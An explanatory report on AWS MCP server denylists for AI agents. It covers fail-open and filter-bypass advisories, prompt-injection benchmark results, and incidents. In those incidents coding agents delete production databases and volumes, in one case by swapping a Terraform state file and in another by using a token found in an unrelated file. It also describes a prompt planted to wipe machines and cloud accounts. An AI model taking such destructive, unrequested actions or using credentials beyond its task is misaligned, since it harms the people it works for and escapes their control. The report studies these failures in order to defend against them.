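Suppose a developer has put `aws iam delete-user` on the `denyList`. When the laptop wakes from sleep, the coding assistant starts the server before the network is ready, so the load fails. A minute later the connection comes back, and the agent can use AWS as usual. If the agent then tries to delete the IAM user John, the server doesn't check the list before the request goes to IAM. If the developer has administrator rights, IAM deletes the user.

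The server failed open, meaning that it let requests through when its check couldn't run. A server that failed closed would have refused them, either by shutting down with an error or by starting but rejecting commands until the data loaded. Security engineers call AWS's mistake "Non-exit on Failed Initialization", which suggests that shutting down is the usual remedy.

Failing open is difficult to notice because only a forbidden command would behave differently. The agent still lists its virtual machines and copies its files as usual. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3549* (2026), the fuller advisory, describes the server as skipping the check "silently" and lists 69 affected releases. Version 1.0.0 dates from October 2025, so the flaw lasted through at least nine months of frequent updates before AWS published the fix.

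Someone who carefully tested the list with a throwaway user could also have missed the flaw, because it depended on what happened each time the server started. A test run after a launch with a good connection would pass, but the list could still fail after the next launch. To catch this kind of failure, the server or its startup script has to try a forbidden command at every launch and stop if the command isn't refused.

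The drawback of failing closed is that a brief network problem would leave the agent unable to run any AWS commands. This hardly matters for a coding assistant, because it can't reach AWS without a network anyway and the developer can restart the server. It matters more for an agent that handles outages at night, when the network may already be unreliable and nobody is awake to restart the server. Even then, an operator would probably rather know that the agent has stopped than have it continue without its restrictions.

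AWS notes that the flaw had this effect only if the user had not turned on the server's "fail-closed modes". AWS doesn't name these modes in the bulletin, but it probably means read-only mode and the setting that requires consent for every change. A developer who used only a denylist, the simplest way to set up the policy, had no such protection.

A program can also fail partly open. When alexei-led's filter couldn't read a user's file, it fell back to the built-in list. That list still kept the agent from creating users, but if the file had added `aws dynamodb delete-table`, the agent could delete tables again. The server logged an error when it couldn't read the file, but if the user had mistyped the file's location, it used the built-in list without logging anything. The new sandbox may have a similar weakness. It defaults to `auto`, and the existence of a separate `required` setting suggests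 that `auto` runs commands without a sandbox when the machine doesn't support one.

For CVE-2026-16584, AWS advised people who couldn't upgrade immediately to use narrow IAM permissions or restart the server once the connection was back. Narrow permissions are better because they don't depend on anyone noticing that the server started incorrectly.

### Restrictions with another way around

In the other flaws, the check ran but missed some ways of doing what it was supposed to prevent. These flaws affect file access and read-only modes, not denylists of AWS commands, but the programming problem is similar.

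AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) describes a flaw in the self-hosted server's limits on local files. In the affected versions, both the default limit and the stricter setting that forbids local files left open an alternative route that could bring the contents of any local file into the application the developer was using. This could expose a file of passwords to the model, for instance. Exploit Intel, a site that collects vulnerability records, gives the flaw a score of 5.5, lower than the startup flaw's, partly because this one exposed data but didn't let anyone change it.

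IAM could not have prevented this, because it doesn't control local files. The only remedy AWS offered was to upgrade. Running the server in a container with access to only the files it needs would have put fewer files at risk. The credentials folder is harder to protect, since the server usually has to read it.

The DocumentDB server lets an agent query Amazon DocumentDB, a database that stores records as documents. An aggregation query passes data through several stages, which might select last month's orders, group them by customer and add up the totals. Most stages only read, but a few can write their results back to the database. The server's read-only mode didn't block those stages, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026), so an agent that was supposed only to read could change data.

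The server evidently treated an aggregation as a read, although an aggregation can also write, depending on its stages. A command denylist has the same problem when a command's effect depends on its arguments. AWS recommended giving the server a database user without write permission, so that the database refuses any change, however the query is written.

AWS published three more bulletins of this kind in the first days of September 2026. Two concern its server for PostgreSQL and one concerns its server for MySQL, both widely used databases that take commands in SQL.

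| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Server | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4270 | 16 March | AWS API | 0.2.14 to before 1.3.9 | 1.3.9 | 5.5 |
| CVE-2026-16584 | 23 July | AWS API | 0.2.13 to 1.3.46 | 1.3.47 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2026-18954 | 5 August | DocumentDB | Before 1.0.12 | 1.0.12 | None in the bulletin |
| CVE-2026-85787 | 4 September | PostgreSQL | Before 1.1.7 | 1.1.7 | None in the bulletin |
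| CVE-2026-85788 | 9 September | MySQL | Up to 1.0.21 | 1.0.23 | None in the bulletin |
| CVE-2026-87911 | 9 September | PostgreSQL | Before 1.1.7, in some set-ups | 1.1.7 | None in the bulletin |

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses version 3.1 of the CVSS scale and the second uses version 4.0.

The flaw described in AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) is the closest to a failed denylist. The PostgreSQL server's list of forbidden SQL was incomplete, so some statements that changed data could pass as reads. An attacker without an account could exploit this by placing SQL in content that the server would process when a legitimate user was working with it, as in a prompt injection.

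In AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), the MySQL server misread statements that contained comments. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) is more serious but affects fewer people. A statement could pass the PostgreSQL server's read-only check and still run programs on the machine hosting the database. This required that the customer ran that machine and had connected the agent with a database role that could do almost anything, relying on the check to restrict it.

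SQL is harder to filter than AWS CLI commands because a single SQL statement can contain other statements, comments and function calls, whereas an AWS CLI command has one service and one operation near the beginning. These bulletins are therefore weak evidence about how well a list of AWS commands works. Of the two flaws in the AWS API server, one involved a denylist that wasn't running and the other involved files, so neither let a command get past a working denylist. Shell commands are closer to SQL in structure, so the lists of forbidden or pre-approved shell commands in some coding agents are open to flaws like those in SQL filters.

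AWS drew a different conclusion from these failures than alexei-led did. It repaired the filters and told customers to restrict the database role as well, describing the combination as defence in depth. It also called the MySQL server's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and said the real boundary is the database user's permissions. AWS has the resources to keep repairing a filter, and a customer who has already restricted the role loses little by having one. But customers may trust a setting called "read-only" without reading the bulletin that explains its limits.

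### What the advisories leave out

An advisory reports that a filter could fail, but estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many dangerous commands agents sent to these servers and how many got through. AWS publishes neither number. CVE-2026-16584 may have left thousands of sessions without a denylist, or very few. It would have caused harm only in sessions where the agent also tried a forbidden command that its credentials allowed.

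A severity score doesn't fill the gap, because it describes how much damage a flaw could do and how hard it is to exploit. Exploit Intel's record for CVE-2026-4270 lists no known exploitation and estimates a probability of about 0.02% that anyone will exploit it in the near term. That estimate comes from a statistical model and covers attackers, not agents that trigger the flaw by mistake.

The number of advisories is also a poor measure of how bad the filters are. Outside researchers reported most of the flaws in AWS's servers, so the count depends partly on how many people were looking. A server with no advisories may never have been examined, and three bulletins in six days could mean either that the database servers were unusually weak or that researchers had started paying attention to them.

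Security advisories leave out failures that follow from a denylist's design. If a developer copies AWS's sample policy and the agent empties a bucket with `aws s3 rm`, the server has worked as AWS documented, so there is no flaw to report. Such failures may cause more harm than programming errors do.

Successes are missing from the record too, because refusals usually appear only in the server's local logs. Even a complete set of those logs would need interpretation. When the server stops an agent from deleting an employee's user account, the log entry looks the same whether the denylist prevented an outage, because the employee still works at the company, or only delayed a routine task, because the employee has left.

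## What controlled experiments say about blocking agents' tool calls

Unlike security advisories, controlled experiments can measure how often a blocking rule fails. Researchers plant attacks, run an agent on the same tasks with and without the rule, and count how often the harmful action happens and how often the agent finishes its work.

A short search of preprints found no experiment that tests a denylist of cloud commands on a working agent or compares such a list with IAM policy. The closest experiments involve agents that handle email, payments and medical records, so their results apply only partly to agents that call cloud APIs.

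### Rules that refuse by default

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and refuses any call that matches neither. IAM treats explicit denies and missing permissions in much the same way, so Progent resembles a narrow IAM policy more than a denylist, although it runs beside the agent and IAM does not.

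A language model writes most of the rules. It reads the user's request and the list of tools, then drafts a policy for that one task. As the agent gathers more information, the model can propose changes to the policy. A change takes effect automatically only if a solver, a program that settles logical questions, confirms that the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval.

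Shi and colleagues used two prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rules in every test. It also ran the agent, except where the table names another model. Except in the two set-ups marked in the table, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user.

| Set-up | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
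|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Same, but the first policy never changes | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| Same, but a careful person reviews each policy and expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rows for the two more resistant models are probably a better guide to current agents. For those models, the rules still stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but far fewer attacks would have succeeded without the rules. Agents without such rules don't always resist attacks this well, however. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that carefully crafted attacks on four models succeeded an average of 90.55% of the time in one agent design and 79.05% in another, both with no outside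 rules.

The comparison also included a simpler defence, in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent, and the agent completed fewer tasks with it. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the defence not checking a tool call's arguments, which means it has to allow every use of a tool or none. AWS's `denyList` has the same limitation, although it blocks the tools it names instead of allowing them.

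Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Manually written rules reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

### Rules that let everything else through

The evidence on denylists is thinner. One experiment uses MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that read and update medical records. Hong and colleagues (2026) produced a safety policy of 88 rules, which GPT-5.2 drafted, and wrote checks by hand for 23 of them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, give the results:

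| What the agent had | Unsafe runs on ordinary tasks | Unsafe runs on prompts meant to cause violations |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 39% | 78% |
| Fixed tools | 23% | 62% |
| Fixed tools and the 23 checks | 0% | 0% |

Fixed tools alone made the agent safer, which gives some support to servers that offer separate `delete_user` and `list_users` tools instead of one general `call_aws`. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Hong and colleagues counted a run as unsafe only if it broke one of the 23 rules they had written checks for, so the checks could hardly fail. Testing AWS's sample denylist only on its own five entries would have the same problem.

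Mondl and colleagues, who work for the security company Sondera, had Gemini 3 Pro translate the 88-rule policy into Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. The resulting policy allows any call that no rule forbids, so it is in effect a denylist that can also check arguments. They replayed recorded runs through it instead of running new agents. Among the runs that Hong's checks had made "0% unsafe", the Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on adversarial ones.

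Mondl and colleagues rightly present this as better coverage of the policy, but the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing anything. If the recorded agents never asked, which seems likely, the rules would block correct changes along with dangerous ones. A live agent might read the refusal, ask for confirmation and continue, but a replay can't show that. Mondl and colleagues did not measure completed tasks, and they warn that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

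Among these experiments, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to testing cloud commands. It describes a filter with 170 rules that allows a command by default if no rule or risk pattern matches. Yang tested the filter on 630 labelled commands, including some for cloud services, Kubernetes (a system for running software in containers) and Terraform. It gave the right verdict on 96.7% of them. It allowed about 99% of the 188 safe commands and blocked about 93% of the 344 dangerous ones, so roughly twenty dangerous commands got some other verdict.

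No agent took part in this test. More importantly, when a command exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the command in the test. Yang discloses this, but the score still reflects a denylist whose author had already seen many of its gaps. A developer writing a denylist for an AWS account doesn't see its gaps in advance.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 denylists of shell commands from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could not fully block the file operations they targeted. These percentages don't apply to AWS commands, which have a more regular structure, but the underlying problem is the same.

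### The cost in completed tasks

Shi and colleagues report that when not under attack, agents on different models completed as many tasks with Progent as without it, or slightly fewer. Under attack, they completed more with Progent than without it, probably because a blocked agent went back to the user's task instead of following the attacker's instructions.

Blocking a call can help even without an attacker. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a forbidden change can silently spoil a task's result, so blocking it can raise the success rate. For example, if an agent picks the wrong person named John, a refusal gives it a chance to look again. The paper limits this claim to cases where a program can decide from the current state whether the change is forbidden, the tool would otherwise permit it, and the tasks lead agents to attempt it.

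*Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports the strongest result of this kind. It describes permissions that cover only the operations a user's task implies, and reports that they allowed every harmless task and blocked every adversarial call, both on AgentDojo and in one other deployment. The perfect scores may mean that the tasks were easy to tell apart from the attacks. A request such as "Clean up the old test databases" is harder to turn into an exact list of permitted calls.

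Progent could refuse tool calls by default without blocking much of the agent's work, partly because the model wrote a new policy for every task. Only 6% of the later policy updates needed approval. Administrators don't normally rewrite an IAM role for each request, so a standing role has to be broader than these task-specific policies or block more of the agent's work. The closest AWS equivalent is a session policy written for a single task.

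Progent's message for blocked calls also depends on refusing by default. The message is to "try other tools or arguments", which is reasonable advice when every call that isn't explicitly allowed fails. On a server with a denylist, the same message could lead an agent blocked from running `aws s3api delete-object` to try `aws s3 rm`, which would succeed if it weren't on the denylist.

### Whether the attackers knew the rules

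An attack written for an undefended agent is a weak test of a defence, since a real attacker may change tactics. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks adapted to Progent. Two added text urging the model that writes Progent's rules to permit more tools, and the third used AgentVigil, a program that automatically searches for injections that work. All three raised the attack success rate only marginally, even though the researchers approved every expansion of the agent's permissions.

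This is good evidence for Progent, but it has little bearing on a fixed denylist or IAM policy, because neither uses a model that an attacker could persuade. An attacker who knows a fixed list would look for something it permits. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

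*Sapien* (2026) describes a more demanding test that isolates the effect of the rules. In ordinary tests, an attack can also fail because the model itself resists the injection. *Sapien* instead gives the policy and a harmful goal to an attacking agent that runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attack succeeds if this agent finds a series of permitted calls that reaches the goal. AWS's short sample policy would do badly on this test.

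AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts a call, so its results can understate how well blocking works. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls, and tests it on AgentDojo with a Gemma model and a Llama model. Without the rules, 59.0% of the attacks on the Llama agent's Slack tasks succeeded. With them, the measured rate was still 10.5%, although no malicious call had run. Shi and colleagues had to correct their results by hand for one Slack attack that AgentDojo counted this way.

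AgentDojo's score can also miss real harm. In nine office runs, the Llama agent carried out deletions that the attacker had ordered, but the score did not count them, which is a serious omission for a cloud customer. The score did count a travel run in which the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, although the written policy didn't forbid doing so.

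### From a few tools to thousands of operations

Research on agents that operate cloud systems focuses more on whether they can do the work than on blocking their tool calls. For example, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares how well agents perform when they use command lines, code libraries and web portals.

*OpenKedge* (2026) demonstrates blocking in two simulated cloud incidents. In one, an agent proposed shutting down a virtual machine that it had wrongly identified as unused. A policy engine checked what depended on the machine and blocked the shutdown. In the other, the engine blocked a proposal to shrink a cluster during peak traffic. The engine used facts that a list of command names doesn't contain, and the changes it approved ran with short-lived AWS credentials of limited scope. These are only two demonstrations,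 and they don't show how well a denylist alone or an IAM role alone would have worked.

The case for enforcing rules at the provider also relies more on design arguments than on measurements. Podala Narasimha (2026) argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a rule at the Kubernetes API server holds even if an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway in front of its tools. This reasoning is sound and also applies to IAM, but the paper reports no measured attack rates. When Progent runs as a proxy, it can also be bypassed, because it can't check built-in tools that don't go through MCP.

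The way the rules work carries over best to cloud APIs, because fixed checks, refusal by default and conditions on arguments apply in the same way whether the tool sends an email or deletes a database.

The benchmark percentages don't carry over to AWS. Benchmark agents have a small, fixed set of tools, and Progent's rule-writing model receives descriptions of all of them. AWS has thousands of operations, many with similar names, and similar tools caused most of Progent's failures on ASB. A model choosing permissions from that many operations would probably make more mistakes.

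Nearly all the attack figures also concern planted instructions, whereas many cloud accidents start with an agent's own mistake. Shi and colleagues excluded harm that stays within the permissions a task needs. They left out two travel attacks that steered the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because no permission rule could reasonably catch them. An agent that is allowed to delete test databases and deletes the wrong one presents much the same problem.

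## What incidents with destructive cloud commands show

Benchmarks use invented accounts, so they can't show how agents reach real accounts or whose permissions the agents use there. Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 have enough published detail to examine whether the destructive command would have been checked by a command denylist in a cloud MCP server, and whether a narrower permission would have stopped it.

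### A prompt planted in Amazon's coding extension

In July 2025, a hacker added instructions for an AI agent to Amazon Q Developer, the VS Code extension for Amazon's coding assistant. The hacker wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the extension's build configuration, meaning that the token gave too much access. The hacker used it to commit code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

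The agent's instructions were to return the user's machine to a near-factory state. The agent was to delete local files through bash, then find the AWS profiles on the machine and use them to delete cloud resources. Tom's Hardware quotes three AWS CLI commands that the prompt gave as examples: `ec2 terminate-instances`, `s3 rm` and `iam delete-user`. The prompt also referred the agent to the AWS CLI documentation, where it could have found others.

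None of this ran. Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* explains that the hacker designed the code to call the Q Developer CLI, Amazon's agent for the terminal, but a syntax error prevented it. AWS says that no customer's environment changed. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the hacker acknowledged the code wouldn't work. The case is good evidence of the route an attacker would choose, but not of whether the agent would have followed the instructions.

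### An outage in AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people gave these details to the Financial Times, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but nobody had to approve this one.

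Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says that the interruption was brief and confined to one region, and that it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Neither side has mentioned lost data or published the command.

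### A course platform deleted through Terraform

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, as he recounts under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the Terraform setup that already ran a live platform for online courses, but he had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

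Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer. Without the file, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create everything again. He stopped it partway and asked Claude to find the duplicates with the AWS CLI and delete only those. While Claude worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. Claude unpacked it and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. It then reported that it couldn't finish through the AWS CLI and would run `terraform destroy` instead. This command deletes the resources listed in the state file, which now included the live course platform.

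The platform's network, load balancers and database, which held two and a half years of coursework, disappeared along with the database's automatic snapshots. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own console. AWS restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev mentions no separate role for the agent, and its credentials evidently allowed it to delete most of what was in his account.

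### A customer database deleted through Railway's API

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), the company's agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, says that it ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data.

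The agent looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used `curl` to send a `volumeDelete` request, and Railway deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Abdelwahab reports in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming the recovery in a post dated 27 April.

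### Would a denylist have seen the command?

None of these accounts mentions a command denylist, so the answers below are inferences from what the people involved reported.

| Incident | Would a denylist in a cloud MCP server have seen the command? | Would a narrower permission have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | No, because the prompt told the agent to use the AWS CLI through a shell | Yes for cloud resources, if every AWS profile on the machine was narrow |
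| Kiro | Unknown, because nobody has published the command or its route | Probably, on Amazon's account |
| Course platform | No, because Terraform calls AWS directly | Yes for the database, but perhaps not for the rest of the platform |
| PocketOS | No, because the agent called Railway's API with `curl` | Yes, if the token had excluded volume deletion or the production environment |

In three of the four cases, the command bypassed the server. Some of the commands would have run even if they had gone through one. If an agent had followed the Amazon Q prompt through AWS's self-hosted server with the sample policy, the server would have refused `aws iam delete-user` but run `aws s3 rm` and `aws ec2 terminate-instances`.

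A denylist could have made Grigorev's incident worse. The agent's first deletions used the AWS CLI, and he reports no harm from them. The harm came after the agent found that it couldn't finish with the CLI and switched to Terraform. Grigorev doesn't say what the obstacle was, but a refusal from a denylist could have had the same effect and caused the switch sooner. Although this is speculative, it is a reason for a server's refusal message to include an instruction to stop and ask the user.

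If "the environment" that Kiro deleted was a CloudFormation stack, and Kiro had deleted it through the self-hosted server, the sample `elicitList` would have prompted the engineer for consent. An engineer who had already let Kiro go ahead with its plan would probably have agreed.

Railway offers agents an MCP server with a fixed set of tools. An agent can still call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The server's sign-in method is more useful because it leaves no token on the disk for an agent to find. Users sign in through the browser, and the server uses short-lived tokens.

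Later incidents in 2026 are no better as examples of what a denylist could block. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. The case involved Supabase, a database hosting service, and Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure from code. If the deletion went through Prisma, it was a database command, which a list of cloud commands wouldn't contain. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was cleaning up a test copy on a developer's Windows computer. It followed links out of the copy and deleted 48,218 working files without making any cloud request. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server, so a list of cloud commands may not have applied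 there either.

### Would a narrower permission have stopped it?

The Amazon Q prompt told the agent to search for AWS profiles, so giving the agent a read-only role wouldn't have protected a developer who kept an administrator's profile on the same machine. It wouldn't have protected local files either. The most important permission was the one on AWS's own GitHub token. If the token hadn't allowed commits to the extension's repository, the hacker couldn't have used it to put the prompt into a release.

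Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage implies that a correctly configured role would have prevented it, and that is probably right. But Amazon hasn't said which permission the engineer should have lacked. People who maintain a service sometimes need to delete part of it and rebuild it, so a correctly configured role might have allowed the same actions. Amazon may have added peer review as well as fixing the role because it expected engineers to keep needing those permissions.

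Grigorev's agent had a legitimate reason to delete resources, so a read-only role would not have suited its task. An explicit deny on `rds:DeleteDBInstance` for the production database would have stopped the agent from deleting it, even through Terraform. The agent might still have deleted the network and load balancers, but Grigorev rebuilt those fairly quickly from his Terraform files, and only the data was hard to replace.

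Tags would have protected the platform less reliably, since the same Terraform files created both the originals and the duplicates and may have given them the same tags. Separate AWS accounts would have been safer, because credentials for the new website's account would normally have given the agent no access to the course platform, whatever state file it used. Grigorev is now considering separate accounts for development and production.

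The PocketOS case is the hardest to assess, partly because Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane says they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. Crane's token had access to his whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that this was because Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to pick.

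A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted the token for managing domains, presumably including those of the live service, so he might well have chosen one for production. Abdelwahab's description doesn't suggest that a production token could be allowed to change domains but not delete volumes. Only OAuth offers finer permissions, and Railway designed it for third-party apps acting on a user's behalf. Railway's reply therefore seems to answer Crane's complaint that tokens can't be limited by environment, but not his complaint that they can't be limited by operation.

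An AWS IAM role that allows only `route53:ChangeResourceRecordSets`, the permission to edit domain records, can't delete a database or a storage volume. An agent that found credentials for that role could still take a website offline by changing its records, but the customers' data would remain.

### Delays, backups and approval

For PocketOS, a delay before deletion would probably have helped more than a denylist or a narrower token. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API deleted it immediately. Railway has since given the API the same delay. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost all of the 48 hours left. A delay also works even if nobody predicted which command an agent would use or which token it would find.

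Deletion protection might have saved Grigorev's database. When it is on, AWS refuses to delete the database, even for an administrator, until someone turns it off. Grigorev has now enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. He points out that somebody can still disable it through the command line, and an agent trying to get around the refusal could do the same. An administrator can prevent this by denying the agent `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, but this also stops the agent from making other changes to the database.

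Neither Grigorev nor Crane could restore his data from ordinary backups. AWS deleted the automatic snapshots together with the database, and Railway's API call removed the volume's backups from view along with the volume. Both men recovered their data from copies they couldn't see and hadn't known they could rely on. In the Supabase case, backups restored only part of the data. A backup is much safer if the credentials an agent might find can't delete it, which often means keeping it in a different account. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, and an automated job restores one every night to check that it works.

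Human approval has a mixed record. Grigorev saw that the agent was about to run `terraform destroy`, thought its reasoning was logical and let it continue. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but his timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation. The list would have included the production database. He no longer lets the agent execute Terraform, and he now reads every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

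Approval would probably have worked better at PocketOS, because nobody there wanted to delete anything and even a distracted person might have questioned the request. Crane wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message. Agents running overnight would then have to wait until morning, which seems acceptable when the request is to delete a production database.

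After Replit's agent, which builds and runs software for users, deleted data from a user's production database in July 2025, the company began to separate development and production databases automatically, Fortune (2025) reports. This makes it harder for an agent to delete production data by mistake. The separation would also have worked for PocketOS and the Supabase user, as long as the agent couldn't find production credentials.

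### How reliable the accounts are

The four incidents can't be used to estimate how often denylists fail, because there is no sign that any of the agents was using one, and a deletion that a denylist blocked would probably not have been reported. The sample also overrepresents unusual ways of deleting resources, since an agent that deletes something with an ordinary command in a test account doesn't make the news.

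*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a larger collection from the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Like a count of advisories, this count can't give a failure rate.

The companies also have reasons to describe events in their own favour. Amazon sells both Kiro and the access controls it blames, though its explanation isn't wholly convenient, because it admits a configuration mistake inside Amazon. Its statements about a second incident are hard to reconcile. In its post, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees, so outsiders can't check their account either.

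Abdelwahab uses much of Railway's post to promote its products for agents. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when his customers were in trouble and he had no promise that the data would be recovered. His statement that the backups were gone was reasonable then but proved too pessimistic. Grigorev's account is probably the most reliable of the four on what went wrong, because he blames himself and gives a step-by-step timeline.

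Crane also treats the agent's written "confession" as evidence of why it acted. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the facts, but a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the true one. The request that reached Railway is better evidence, and both sides published it.

Details change as other people retell these incidents. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the PocketOS agent found an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both say it was a Railway token. The difference matters here because IAM had no part in the PocketOS incident.
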